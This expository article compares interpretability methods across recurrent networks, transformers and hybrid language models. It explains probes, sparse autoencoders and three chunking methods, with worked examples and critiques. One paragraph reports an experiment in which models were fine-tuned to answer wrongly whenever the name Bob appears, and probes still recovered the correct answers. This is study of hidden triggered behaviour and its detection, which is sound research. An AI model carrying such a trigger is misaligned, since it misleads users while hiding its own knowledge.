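# Finding the same concepts in recurrent networks and transformer language models

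## Recurrent networks, transformers and what counts as a concept

Interpretability research studies which properties of an input are encoded in a trained neural network's internal activity, and how that activity leads to an output. Most of this work concerns the transformer, the design behind most large language models. Recurrent networks are an older family that processes a sequence one item at a time, and many recent language models include a new form of them. Some interpretability methods need only a vector of activity for each item of input, so researchers can apply the same method to a recurrent network with 12 units and to LLaMA-3, a transformer from Meta with billions of parameters. It is harder to tell whether the method finds the same concepts in both. The answer depends on what researchers can inspect in each kind of network and on what they count as a concept.

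### How the networks carry information forward

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_t$, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce $-\log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$, averaged over a large body of text. The text has no labels marking nouns or French passages, so if the model's activity comes to encode such properties, it does so because they help with prediction. Small networks trained on artificial sequences also predict the next token, but their vocabulary may have only a few letters.

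The architectures differ in how information about earlier tokens reaches the current one. A small recurrent network keeps a single vector, the hidden state, and updates it at each step:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

In the plain version, $f$ multiplies the old hidden state and the new input by weight matrices, adds the results and squashes each entry into a fixed range. The weights are the same at every step, and the next-token scores come from $h_t$ alone, so that vector must hold everything the network retains of the past. If a training sequence alternates between AB and AC, the hidden state after an A must depend on which pair came last, because A alone does not determine the next letter.

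Plain recurrent networks of this kind go back to Jeffrey Elman's work of 1990. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) lists two well-known variants that hold information better over long sequences. The LSTM, from 1997, adds a second vector, called the cell state, and gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the cell state to erase, how much to write and how much to pass on. The GRU, from 2014, has no separate cell state and uses its gates to blend the old hidden state with a newly computed candidate state.

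A transformer passes no such summary from step to step. It turns each token into a vector and sends all the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector for each token the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back:

$$r_t^{(l)} = r_t^{(l-1)} + F_l\big(r_1^{(l-1)}, \dots, r_t^{(l-1)}\big)$$

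Here $l$ numbers the layers and $t$ the tokens. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into next-token scores. Within a layer, an MLP (a small network of individual neurons) processes each token's vector separately, while attention moves information between tokens. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head compares the current token with every earlier one, assigns each a weight $A_{tj}$, and adds the weighted sum $W_O \sum_{j \le t} A_{tj} W_V r_j$ to the current token's residual stream, where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices. A head can therefore retrieve a detail from anywhere earlier in the text, but computation grows with the square of the text's length, and the model must keep an entry in memory for every token it has processed.

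Recurrent language models such as Mamba and RWKV are a third case. They keep the stack of layers and the residual stream but put a recurrence in the place of attention. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, define the class by its cost: a recurrent model generates text with constant memory, in time that grows only in proportion to length. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, write out a Mamba layer in a form that shows both of its vectors. In slightly simplified notation:

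$$S_t = F_a(c_t) \circ S_{t-1} + F_b(c_t), \qquad r_t^{(l)} = r_t^{(l-1)} + W_o(s_t \circ g_t)$$

The term $c_t$ is the layer's input after a short convolution has mixed it with the inputs of the few preceding tokens. The first equation updates the recurrent state $S_t$, a fixed-size memory that each layer passes from one token to the next. $F_a$ sets how much of the old state survives, and $F_b$ supplies what the current token adds. The second equation is the familiar addition to the residual stream. It contains $s_t$, which the layer reads out of its recurrent state, multiplied entry by entry ($\circ$) by a gate $g_t$. Information therefore moves upward through the layers in the residual stream and forward through the text in the recurrent states.

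Many current models combine recurrent layers with attention. Recurrent layers need less computation than attention on long texts, while attention retrieves exact content that a fixed-size state may have lost. Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs*, call such hybrids the leading paradigm among state-of-the-art open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), which may slightly overstate their position. Of the 138 model designs catalogued in Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, 23 have layers of the DeltaNet, Lightning or Kimi Delta type, and another nine have Mamba or similar layers. That is just under a quarter, although the catalogue goes back to GPT-2, which lowers the share. Bandarkar and colleagues also list the MiniMax family among the hybrids, but Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* records attention in all 60 layers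 of MiniMax M3.1-Flash, released in October 2026.

Some of the largest open models are hybrids. Kimi K3 has 69 recurrent layers and 24 attention layers, according to its model card, and its November 2026 successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, keeps the same split. Qwen says that Qwen3.8-27B has 64 layers, arranged in 16 groups of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer. Ling 3.1 Flash has seven recurrent layers for every attention layer. Purely recurrent models are now rare at this scale. xLSTM 7B is the only entry in Raschka's catalogue with no self-attention. Most experiments on recurrent language models have used Mamba and RWKV without any attention, and Paulo and colleagues left out the hybrid Striped Hyena 7B because its attention layers put it outside their definition.

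### What each network offers for inspection

| Network | Vectors available | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Small recurrent network | Hidden state (an LSTM also has a cell state) | One per token |
| Transformer | Residual stream | One per layer and token |
| Recurrent language model | Residual stream | One per layer and token |
| | Recurrent state, often a matrix | One per layer, updated at each token |
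| Hybrid | Residual stream | One per layer and token |
| | Recurrent state | As above, in the recurrent layers only |

The literature does not use these names consistently. Paulo and colleagues write the residual vector as $h$ and call it the hidden state, while in the equations of Wang and colleagues $h$ is the recurrent state. In a small recurrent network, one vector is both the memory and the basis of the prediction, so recording $h_t$ captures everything the network carries forward (for an LSTM, the cell state must be recorded too). In a recurrent language model, however, the residual stream passes information between layers at a single token, and the memory is stored elsewhere.

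The memory is also much larger than the residual vector. In Qwen3.8-27B, the residual vector has 5,120 entries, while each recurrent layer stores a 128 by 128 matrix for each of its 48 value heads, or 786,432 numbers in total. A study of the residual stream covers only what the layers have read out of this memory for the current token. Young (2026) notes in *WriteSAE* that a Gated DeltaNet layer writes a matrix into its state at each token, and that a tool with a dictionary of vectors cannot directly replace such a write.

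Some large models no longer have a single residual vector per layer and token. Kimi K3 replaces the uniform running sum with Attention Residuals, which retrieve earlier layers' outputs selectively (Kimi, 2026). *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes the change as letting a layer attend over those outputs instead of extracting them from one crowded sum. Other models, including GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, run four residual streams in parallel. Anyone applying an older method to these models has to choose which vector to use in place of the residual stream. The cross-architecture experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Paulo and colleagues used earlier models that did not require this choice.

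### Four meanings of "concept"

A concept here is a property of the input or expected output that a researcher can read from a network's activity, such as a particular word, a part of speech, a recurring pattern in a story or the last digit of a number. Meeting this definition does not show whether the network understands the concept. Researchers have defined "read" in four ways, which do not always agree.

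On the simplest definition, a concept is a label that can be decoded from a network's activity. A linear probe is a classifier of the form $p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $x$ is an activity vector, $w$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. To test for "the current word is a verb", a researcher collects activity vectors for many words, labels which words are verbs, fits the probe on some of them and measures its accuracy on the rest. High accuracy means that a weighted sum can extract the information, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also pick up something that merely accompanies verbs in the data.

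A concept may instead be a direction in the space of activity vectors. This direction is commonly estimated as the mean activity over examples that have the property minus the mean over examples that lack it. Adding a multiple of the direction to the network's activity should change the output as if the property were more strongly present. This tests whether the network uses the concept, which decoding does not. The direction can differ from a probe's $w$, because fitting a probe also tilts $w$ away from noise that varies along with the concept.

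Both practices rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode concepts as directions. On this view, an activity vector is approximately a sum $\sum_i a_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $a_i$ is the concept's strength in the current input. An early statement of the hypothesis also required each concept to take up a single dimension, but Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued in 2024 that the part about directions matters more. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* disputes the strong form of the hypothesis, which holds that networks encode concepts only as directions. Its counterexample is a recurrent network that stores several items in the same subspace at different orders of magnitude, which the paper compares to the layers of an onion.

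The decimal number 374 encodes three digits as a single point on a line, but no rescaling of the line isolates the 7. To read it, one has to identify the hundreds and subtract them first. Similarly, every direction in an onion code cuts across several layers at once. The paper acknowledges ample evidence for linear encoding in other cases, and disputes only the claim that all encoding is linear. When a linear probe fails, the concept may therefore still be there in another form.

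Other researchers look for chunks, which are patterns of activity over a subset of a network's units that recur when the same concept recurs. They can find a chunk even if the concept does not lie along a direction that the network can scale up or down.

Finally, a concept can be an entry in a learned dictionary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained on the activity vectors of the first, that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few dictionary entries. In the version that Wang and colleagues use,

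$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The first formula gives the strength $f_i$ with which entry $i$ is active on the vector $x$; ReLU sets negative values to zero. The second rebuilds the vector by adding up the entries $d_i$ in those strengths. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} \lvert f_i(x) \rvert$$

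The penalty favours some ways of rebuilding a vector over others. Wang and colleagues gave each SAE 24,576 entries for vectors of 768 dimensions, which allows countless exact reconstructions, most of them meaningless. Because the penalty grows with total activity, it favours solutions in which nearly all the $f_i$ are zero. A higher weight $\lambda$ gives sparser and often more readable descriptions, but less faithful ones. Some newer versions, including Young's, drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest strengths. A feature is an entry together with the inputs on which it is active, and a researcher interprets it by trying to say what those inputs have in common.

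An SAE needs no labels, so it can find concepts that nobody thought to probe for. It also builds in the linear representation hypothesis, since its output is a weighted sum of directions. Two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting points do not learn identical dictionaries, so Wang and colleagues measured that variation separately.

### Methods that do not depend on the architecture

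Much of what researchers know about transformers concerns individual parts, such as a head that attends to the previous token or a neuron that responds to a certain word. These findings do not carry over easily to Mamba, which has no attention heads and, as Wang and colleagues note, hardly any counterpart to a transformer's MLP neurons. They checked by correlating the neurons of Pythia-160M, a small transformer, with the nearest equivalent units in a Mamba of similar size, and found almost no sign of similarity.

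A method is architecture-agnostic if it needs only activity vectors and the inputs that produced them. Probes, chunk searches and SAEs all qualify, and they work equally well on a hidden state or a residual stream. Other methods also depend on how the network is built. The tuned lens, for example, translates the residual stream at an intermediate layer into a next-token prediction, and it relies on layers that add their results to a running vector. Mamba and RWKV have such layers, so Paulo and colleagues could apply the tuned lens to them as well as to transformers, but it has no obvious equivalent in a single-layer network of 12 units.

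Comparing two networks takes a further step because their coordinates have no common meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate a transformer's residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. Entry 40 of one model's vector therefore has no particular relation to entry 40 of another's. A researcher can instead run both models on the same text and test whether a feature in one is active on the same tokens as a feature in the other, or whether inputs that lie close together in one model's space also lie close together in the other's.

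Bandarkar and colleagues take the second route, comparing only the vectors that enter and leave the attention block. They measured how similarly a model represents a sentence in English and its translation into 13 other languages. In models with attention throughout, the similarity rises smoothly towards the middle layers and then falls. In the hybrids it changes abruptly around each full-attention layer, most of all at the first. So the same measurement can be used on different architectures, but its results may still depend on the architecture, and the choice of layer may affect a comparison more in a hybrid than in a transformer.

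### Running, matching and computing alike

The weakest claim that results from such methods can support is that a method works on both architectures. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba 2.8b and BTLM-3b, a transformer of about the same size, to answer questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained the name Bob. They trained linear probes on prompts with the name Alice, where the models answered correctly. On the Bob prompts, the probes still recovered the correct answer from both models' activity. This shows that probing works on Mamba, but because each model had its own probes, it doesn't show whether the two models represent the correct answer in a similar way.

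Showing that two models share concepts requires a measure of similarity between them and a baseline for comparison. Wang and colleagues ran Pythia and Mamba on the same million tokens and, for each SAE feature in Pythia, found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it best. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two copies of Pythia that differed only in their random training seed. Changing the architecture therefore reduced the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed did. However, the closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to individual tokens, which two models with the same tokenizer and training text would almost inevitably share.

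The hardest claim to establish is that both networks compute with their concepts in the same way. The standard example is induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. After "Harry Potter" has appeared once, a second "Harry" makes "Potter" likely. Elhage and colleagues found that small attention-only transformers need at least two attention layers to do this. An earlier head marks each token with the identity of the token before it, and a later head finds the token whose mark matches the current token and copies it. Wang and colleagues traced induction in Mamba and judged its circuit structurally analogous, with one difference. Mamba's short convolution delays a token's content by one step, so it enters the recurrent state at the next token's position. They saw no such shift in transformers. Their analysis was qualitative and covered one kind of circuit in a model with 130 million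 parameters, so it is much weaker evidence than a correlation over hundreds of thousands of features.

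## How chunking finds recurring patterns of activity

Chunking methods look for states that a network returns to whenever a certain pattern appears in its input. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) introduces three such methods, for networks ranging from a recurrent network with a dozen units to LLaMA-3. The methods differ in how many units they can handle and whether a researcher has to know beforehand where a concept occurs.

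### The reflection hypothesis

In psychology, chunking means treating elements that often occur together as one unit. Chess players remember familiar groups of pieces, and Jenny Saffran and colleagues showed in 1996 that eight-month-old infants pick up recurring syllable patterns after a short exposure. Psychologists have also argued that people learn something about the world by chunking, because elements that keep recurring together often have a common cause.

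Wu and colleagues apply the idea to networks. Text has patterns at many levels, from letters and words to phrases and grammatical categories. According to their reflection hypothesis, the activity of a well-trained network should follow paths that "mirror the structure of its training data". In their conference slides, they say that if a network predicts a sequence successfully, its activity should reflect the sequence's structure. If so, researchers can look for recurring patterns in the activity much as people look for them in what they see and hear.

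Wu and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks of different designs and sizes learn similar representations, and suggest that regularities in the data may be the cause. If the hypothesis is right, a recurrent network and a transformer trained on the same text should both have recurring states for the common patterns in that text.

However, the hypothesis as stated doesn't specify how closely activity must mirror the data. A network with random weights also returns to similar states when the same inputs repeat, provided that the influence of older inputs fades, so recurring activity is weak evidence that a network has learned anything. Comparisons with untrained networks and interventions on the activity are stronger tests, and Wu and colleagues ran both.

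### What counts as a chunk

Let $h$ be an activity vector with $d$ entries, and let $C$ be a subset of those entries. A chunk over $C$ is a closed ball around a typical pattern $\bar h_C$. The vector $h$ belongs to the chunk if

$$\frac{\lVert h_C - \bar h_C \rVert_2^2}{d} \le \Delta$$

where $h_C$ is the part of $h$ that lies in $C$, and $\Delta$ limits how far it may stray. Units outside $C$ can take any value. A ball also differs from a direction in that it has a location. If a network doubled its activity along a direction, the concept would simply count as stronger, but the doubled vector could fall outside the ball and no longer count as the concept at all.

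Defining a chunk by a subset of the entries of $h$ makes it depend on the choice of coordinates. Wu and colleagues call these entries neurons, but in LLaMA-3 they recorded the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues showed that its coordinates are largely arbitrary. Rotating the residual stream preserves the distance between two whole vectors but changes which entries stay steady when a concept recurs. Statements such as "this concept occupies 300 units" are therefore hard to compare between a transformer and a small recurrent network, even if the same procedure produced both numbers.

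The three methods have different requirements and return different things:

| Method | Size of network | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete sequence chunking | Few units | None | Sequences of states that recur together |
| Population averaging | Any | Positions where the concept occurs | One ball per concept, over a subset of units |
| Unsupervised chunk discovery | Any | None | A fixed number of typical vectors |

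### Discrete sequence chunking

Discrete sequence chunking turns a network's activity into text and then compresses the text. For each unit separately, a clustering algorithm sorts the values that the unit takes over the whole sequence into a few levels and numbers them. If $M$ gives the number of the nearest level, the state at step $t$ becomes the string

$$l_t = M(h_{t,1})\,M(h_{t,2}) \cdots M(h_{t,d})$$

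with one digit per unit. Suppose a recurrent network with two units reads the sequence EABCDEEABCDE, where ABCD is a word and E is background. Each unit has three levels, numbered 0 (near 0.1), 1 (near 0.5) and 2 (near 0.9).

| Input | Activity at one occurrence | Activity at another | String |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | (0.05, 0.10) | (0.08, 0.04) | 00 |
| A | (0.11, 0.93) | (0.07, 0.88) | 02 |
| B | (0.52, 0.90) | (0.47, 0.95) | 12 |
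| C | (0.91, 0.49) | (0.94, 0.53) | 21 |
| D | (0.89, 0.06) | (0.93, 0.10) | 20 |

The clustering removes the small differences between occurrences, and the activity becomes

00 02 12 21 20 00 00 02 12 21 20 00

A lookup table from strings to letters can now decode the input from the state. To find longer patterns, the algorithm starts with a vocabulary of the five distinct strings and counts neighbouring pairs. Five pairs occur twice: 00–02, 02–12, 12–21, 21–20 and 20–00. The algorithm treats the most frequent state, here 00, as a null state and never merges it. With a frequency threshold of two, it adds three new entries to the vocabulary: [02 12], [12 21] and [21 20].

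Next the algorithm parses the sequence again with the larger vocabulary. If it reads from the left and takes the longest entry that fits, the result has eight items instead of twelve:

00 [02 12] [21 20] 00 00 [02 12] [21 20] 00

In the second round, the pair [02 12]–[21 20] occurs twice, so it becomes the entry [02 12 21 20]. The sequence shrinks to six items, and every remaining pair includes the null state, so the process stops. It has found one recurring four-step pattern in the network's activity, which corresponds to ABCD. The full algorithm also merges overlapping chunks in each round, which this example omits. Text compression and the tokenizers of language models also merge frequent neighbours.

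This kind of chunk is a path through several states, whereas the ball defined above describes activity at a single moment. The chunk also involves every unit, because the algorithm never selects a subset of them.

The null state stops the algorithm from merging the background into the word. Without it, the algorithm would have merged 00 with 02 and 20 with 00, and the chunk would have included an E at each end. But the rule assumes that the sequence has a background. In a sequence that repeats ABCD without a break, all four states are equally common. The algorithm, as given in the published pseudocode, would still have to pick one of them as the null state, so no chunk could cover the whole word.

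Another difficulty is that the algorithm can produce surplus states. In Wu and colleagues' sample lookup table for a network with 12 units and five levels per unit, A, B, C and D have one string each, while E has twelve. The network may well distinguish Es in different contexts, since an E just after a word and an E after a long run of Es call for slightly different predictions. But two of the E strings, 032410212204 and 032010212204, differ in only one digit. The algorithm checks only whether strings are identical, so it treats these two as no more alike than the strings for A and D. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that having more clusters than the data warrant could inflate the number of chunks. Only the most frequent string counts as null, so the other E strings can form chunks of their own.

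Exact matching also limits the method to small networks. Wu and colleagues cite the computation needed to cluster every unit in a large model, but a faster computer would not remove this limit. Suppose each unit falls into its usual level 99 percent of the time, independently of the others. A 12-unit string then matches its usual pattern exactly 89 percent of the time. For the 4,096 units in a layer of the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3, the chance is about one in $10^{18}$, so practically no string would recur.

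### Population averaging

Population averaging works with large vectors because it tolerates deviations and ignores units that vary too much. In exchange, a researcher must say where the concept occurs. Let $V(s)$ be the set of positions at which a concept $s$ appears, such as every token that completes the word "cheese". The method first averages the activity at those positions:

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{|V(s)|} \sum_{j \in V(s)} h_j$$

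It then keeps the units that stay within a tolerance of their mean at every occurrence:

$$C(s) = \{\, i : |h_{j,i} - \bar h_i| \le \mathrm{tol} \ \text{ for all } j \in V(s) \,\}$$

The largest deviation among the training examples sets the limit for the ball:

$$\Delta = \max_{j \in V(s)} \frac{\lVert h_{j,C(s)} - \bar h_{C(s)} \rVert_2^2}{d}$$

A new vector counts as an instance of the concept if its own deviation, computed in the same way, is at most $\Delta$.

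The results depend on the tolerance, so the method tries 40 values, $\mathrm{tol}_n = 2 \times 0.8^n$ for $n = 0, \dots, 39$, which run from 2 down to about 0.0003. Wu and colleagues choose the one that gives the highest true positive rate (the share of real occurrences that the chunk detects) and the lowest false positive rate (the share of other tokens that it wrongly flags) on the training data. Because $\Delta$ is the largest deviation among the training occurrences, all of them fall inside the ball. The true positive rate in training is therefore 100 percent at any tolerance, and only the false positive rate affects the choice.

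A network with four units shows how the choice works. Suppose "cheese" occurs three times in the training text:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First "cheese" | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Second "cheese" | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Third "cheese" | 1.1 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Largest deviation | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The six loosest tolerances, from 2 to 0.66, keep all four units. The third occurrence then deviates most, with a squared distance of $0.01 + 0.36 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.39$, so $\Delta = 0.39/4 = 0.0975$. If the training text also contains "cracker", with activity (0.7, 0.3, −0.2, 0.4), that vector's deviation is $0.28/4 = 0.07$. This is less than $\Delta$, so the vector falls inside the ball and counts as a false positive.

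At the next eight tolerances, from 0.52 to 0.11, the method drops unit 2. The largest squared distance falls to 0.03 and $\Delta$ to 0.0075. "Cracker" now has a deviation of $0.27/4 = 0.0675$, far outside the ball, so the method chooses one of these tolerances. At the remaining 26, it keeps no units, so every vector has a deviation of zero and passes the test, and the false positive rate is 100 percent.

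Suppose a new text contains "cheese" with activity (1.05, −0.9, −0.45, 0.15). Over units 1, 3 and 4 the deviation is $0.0075/4 \approx 0.0019$, and the chunk detects the word. Dropping the erratic unit 2 has therefore done more than remove a false positive, because with that unit included the deviation would have been about 0.30 and the method would have missed the word.

The formula divides by all $d$ units, not just the units kept. This doesn't affect the test within one network, because the same $d$ appears on both sides. Dividing by 3 in the example would make $\Delta$ 0.01 and the new vector's deviation 0.0025, and the result would be the same. Comparisons of $\Delta$ between networks, however, would have to correct for the difference in $d$. If ten units remain and each is 0.1 away from its mean, the deviation is about 0.00002 in LLaMA-3, which has 4,096 units per layer, and about 0.00013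 in the Mamba model that Wu and colleagues tested, which has 768. The second value is more than five times the first, although the patterns are equally tight.

The same caution applies to the number of units in $C(s)$, because a unit that has nearly the same value on every token also passes the tolerance test, though it carries no information about cheese. The search over tolerances cannot remove such a unit, since one tolerance applies to all units. By contrast, the difference-of-means direction described earlier subtracts the average over other tokens, which cancels whatever all tokens share.

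Wu and colleagues use the law of large numbers to argue that the average approaches the true mean as occurrences accumulate, but the law does not apply to the subset of units or the radius $\Delta$. A unit must stay within the tolerance at every occurrence, so a single odd example can exclude it, and the subset at a given tolerance tends to shrink with more text. A single odd example can also set $\Delta$.

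Averaging fails when a network has several distinct states for one concept. Suppose a unit is at 1 when "in" introduces a place and at −1 when it introduces a time. The mean is 0, which the unit never takes. A tolerance below 1 excludes the unit, while a looser one includes it but accepts every value between −1 and 1. The network represents the word clearly in both contexts, but the average matches neither state. Wu and colleagues suspect that this is why their chunks detected words with specific meanings better than they detected prepositions. An earlier version of the work, *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (2025), offers a similar explanation for why chunks from later layers were less reliable than those from earlier ones.

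Population averaging can detect more than the current word because the researcher chooses which positions to average. Averaging the activity one or two tokens after "cheese" gives a chunk for the memory of the word, and doing the same before it gives a chunk for its anticipation. On a small recurrent network, Wu and colleagues also averaged blocks of four successive states over every occurrence of ABCD. The method can therefore capture a pattern that unfolds over time, if the pattern's length is known.

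### Unsupervised chunk discovery

When nobody can say where a concept occurs, or which concepts to look for, a method must find the groups itself. Unsupervised chunk discovery takes $M$ activity vectors $X_1, \dots, X_M$ from one layer and learns a dictionary of $K$ entries $D_1, \dots, D_K$ of the same length. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_{k} \cos(D_k, X_m), \qquad \cos(D_k, X_m) = \frac{D_k \cdot X_m}{\lVert D_k \rVert\, \lVert X_m \rVert}$$

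For each vector, training selects only the entry with the most similar direction and draws the two closer together. In the earlier version of their work, Wu and colleagues used 2,000 entries for each layer of LLaMA-3 and vectors from sentences in Jane Austen's *Emma*.

This is a known clustering problem under another name. Hornik, Feinerer and colleagues (2012), in *Spherical k-Means Clustering*, define spherical k-means as the task of assigning each vector $x_i$ to a cluster $c(i)$ and choosing prototypes $p_1, \dots, p_k$ so as to minimise

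$$\sum_i \big(1 - \cos(x_i, p_{c(i)})\big)$$

For any given prototypes, the best assignment sends each vector to the prototype with the highest cosine. With the dictionary entries as prototypes, the sum becomes

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \big(1 - \max_k \cos(D_k, X_m)\big) = M(1 + \mathcal{L})$$

Since $M$ is fixed, minimising one quantity also minimises the other. The method goes back to *Concept Decompositions for Large Sparse Text Data using Clustering*, in which Dhillon and Modha sorted text documents into clusters and called the centre of each cluster, scaled to length 1, a "concept vector".

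Hornik and colleagues show that, for fixed assignments, a cluster's best prototype points in the direction of the sum of its vectors, each first scaled to length 1. Dictionary entries are such prototypes, so an ideal entry is an average over the positions assigned to it. Population averaging does nearly the same with positions that a researcher has labelled, but it keeps the vectors' original lengths and selects which units to include.

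Cosine similarity ignores length, so the vectors (1, 2) and (10, 20) always go to the same entry. This suits data in which only direction matters, but it loses information if a network encodes something in the size of its activity, as the onion-like recurrent networks described earlier do. The objective also favours clusters of equal tightness. In *Clustering on the Unit Hypersphere using von Mises-Fisher Distributions*, Banerjee, Dhillon and colleagues (2005) derived spherical k-means as a special case of a statistical model in which every cluster can have its own spread. Letting the spread vary gave better results, especially on difficult clustering tasks. In the formal definition of a chunk, each ball has its own radius and subset of units. Unsupervised discovery provides neither, and it assigns every vector to the nearest entry, however poor the match.

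A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, describes a vector as a sum of several entries. Suppose a layer encodes ten independent yes-or-no properties of a token, such as whether it is plural, whether it is French and whether it is inside quotation marks. A sparse autoencoder could in principle represent these with ten entries, activating those that apply. A method that allows one entry per vector needs a separate entry for each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, and no single entry then stands for "French". With 2,000 entries, the label for one token in one layer carries at most 11 bits of information. The clustering approach has an advantage where a network has distinct states that are not sums of simpler ones, because it can give each state a single entry.

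In the tenth layer of LLaMA-3, Wu and colleagues found that the cosine between a vector and its best-matching entry clustered around 0.5. Most vectors had a low similarity to all the other entries, so the assignments were fairly clear. But at a cosine of 0.5, even an optimally scaled entry accounts for only a quarter of the vector's squared length. The other three quarters may contain noise, further concepts or both. Some cosines were close to 1, which Wu and colleagues attribute to predictable tokens such as the markers for the start and end of a text.

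The method treats each token's vector separately, so it cannot find patterns that span several tokens, which discrete sequence chunking can. Wu and colleagues list this as future work, along with a version that does not need the number of dictionary entries fixed in advance. They later tried between 500 and 8,000 entries and found that a larger dictionary did not consistently lower the loss, which they interpreted as a sign of stability. But the best possible loss cannot rise as the dictionary grows, because a larger dictionary could contain all the entries of a smaller one. If they measured the loss on the training vectors, then training had stopped short of the optimum wherever a larger dictionary did worse.

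The usual algorithm for spherical k-means alternates between assigning vectors to prototypes and recomputing the prototypes. Hornik and colleagues point out that it is not guaranteed to find the best solution. The result can depend on the starting point, so two runs on the same layer may produce different dictionaries. Researchers would need to know how much two dictionaries from the same model differ before attributing a difference between Mamba's dictionary and LLaMA-3's to their architectures.

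## Chunking results from a 12-unit network to LLaMA-3

Wu and colleagues began with networks small enough to list every state, trained on sequences whose patterns they had chosen. They then moved to language models, where nobody can list all the states or patterns. The main experiments at the two scales only partly overlap.

| Test | Small recurrent network | LLaMA-3-8B | T5-small, RWKV-4-169M, Mamba-130M |
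|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete sequence chunking | Yes | No | No |
| Population averaging | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unsupervised chunk discovery | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comparison with an untrained network | Yes | No | No |
| Grafting | Yes | Yes | No |

### Twelve units and a four-letter word

The smallest network has 12 hidden units and predicts the next letter of an artificial sequence. In one version, the sequence repeats ABCD. In another, runs of 1 to 20 Es separate the words, and in a third, the letters between words are a random mixture of E, F and G. Training took 160 steps, each on a random stretch of 200 letters.

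In every version, the network's activity visibly repeated whenever ABCD did. For the version with Es, discrete sequence chunking produced the lookup table described earlier, with one state each for A, B, C and D and twelve for E, and this table correctly decoded every letter of a test sequence. Population averaging also worked. With the mixed background, the network's path through ABCD hardly varied between occurrences, other stretches of activity clearly deviated from it, and the number of matching paths equalled the number of times ABCD occurred.

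Perfect decoding was to be expected, because the current letter is an input to the hidden state at every step. With the weight matrices split into their parts, the equations that Wu and colleagues give for the network are

$$h_n = W_h h_{n-1} + W_x x_n + b_h, \qquad o_n = V_h h_n + V_x x_n + b_o$$

where $x_n$ encodes the current letter and the softmax turns $o_n$ into probabilities. The letter also reaches the output through $V_x$, without passing through the hidden state at all. And the task needs almost no memory. B always follows A, C always follows B and D always follows C, so the current letter determines the next one everywhere except in the background. A network with $W_h$ set to zero could still learn the word.

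The equations contain no squashing function, unlike those of a standard recurrent network. They may be incomplete: the stated sizes of the two bias vectors are swapped, and the code may include a nonlinearity that the equations omit. If they are right, however, the hidden state is just a weighted sum of past letters:

$$h_n = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} W_h^k\,(W_x x_{n-k} + b_h)$$

If the influence of earlier letters fades, a long run of Es moves the network towards the same resting state, whatever came before. The published lookup table is consistent with this. Its rows seem to follow the order in which the states first occurred: five E states, then A, B, C and D, then seven more E states. The fifth state, 032010212204, looks like the resting state, and the E states listed after D approach it step by step.

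| E states after D, in the order of the table | Digits that differ from 032010212204 |
|---|---|
| 300000000020 | 10 |
| 340432012022 | 10 |
| 440332412200 | 8 |
| 400040312200 | 6 |
| 402040312202 | 5 |
| 002040312202 | 4 |
| 032010212202 | 1 |

The first four states in the published table also approach it, with 9, 6, 2 and 1 differing digits. A network with a squashing function can settle in the same way, so we can't tell from this pattern whether the equations are complete.

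The many E states may have a simpler explanation. A fading trace of the last word would produce the same list without any learning, whereas Wu and colleagues presume that the network creates the states to tell apart Es in different contexts. These distinctions would also be of little use. If a run is equally likely to have any length from 1 to 20, the chance that the next letter is A rises only from 5 percent after the first E to 8 percent after the eighth. It rises steeply at the end of a long run, from 17 percent after 15 Es to 100 percent after 20, but the table seems to have no further states for that stretch. The network may still count that far, but through differences too small for a code with five levels per unit to capture.

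### Overwriting the small network's state

To test whether the network uses these states, Wu and colleagues grafted them into it. They took a network that had read E and then A, and therefore predicted B. They replaced its hidden state with the stored state for A, B or C and supplied B, C or D, respectively, as the next input. The prediction changed to C, D or E, as expected. But the new input alone could explain this, since C always followed B in training and the current letter has its own route to the output.

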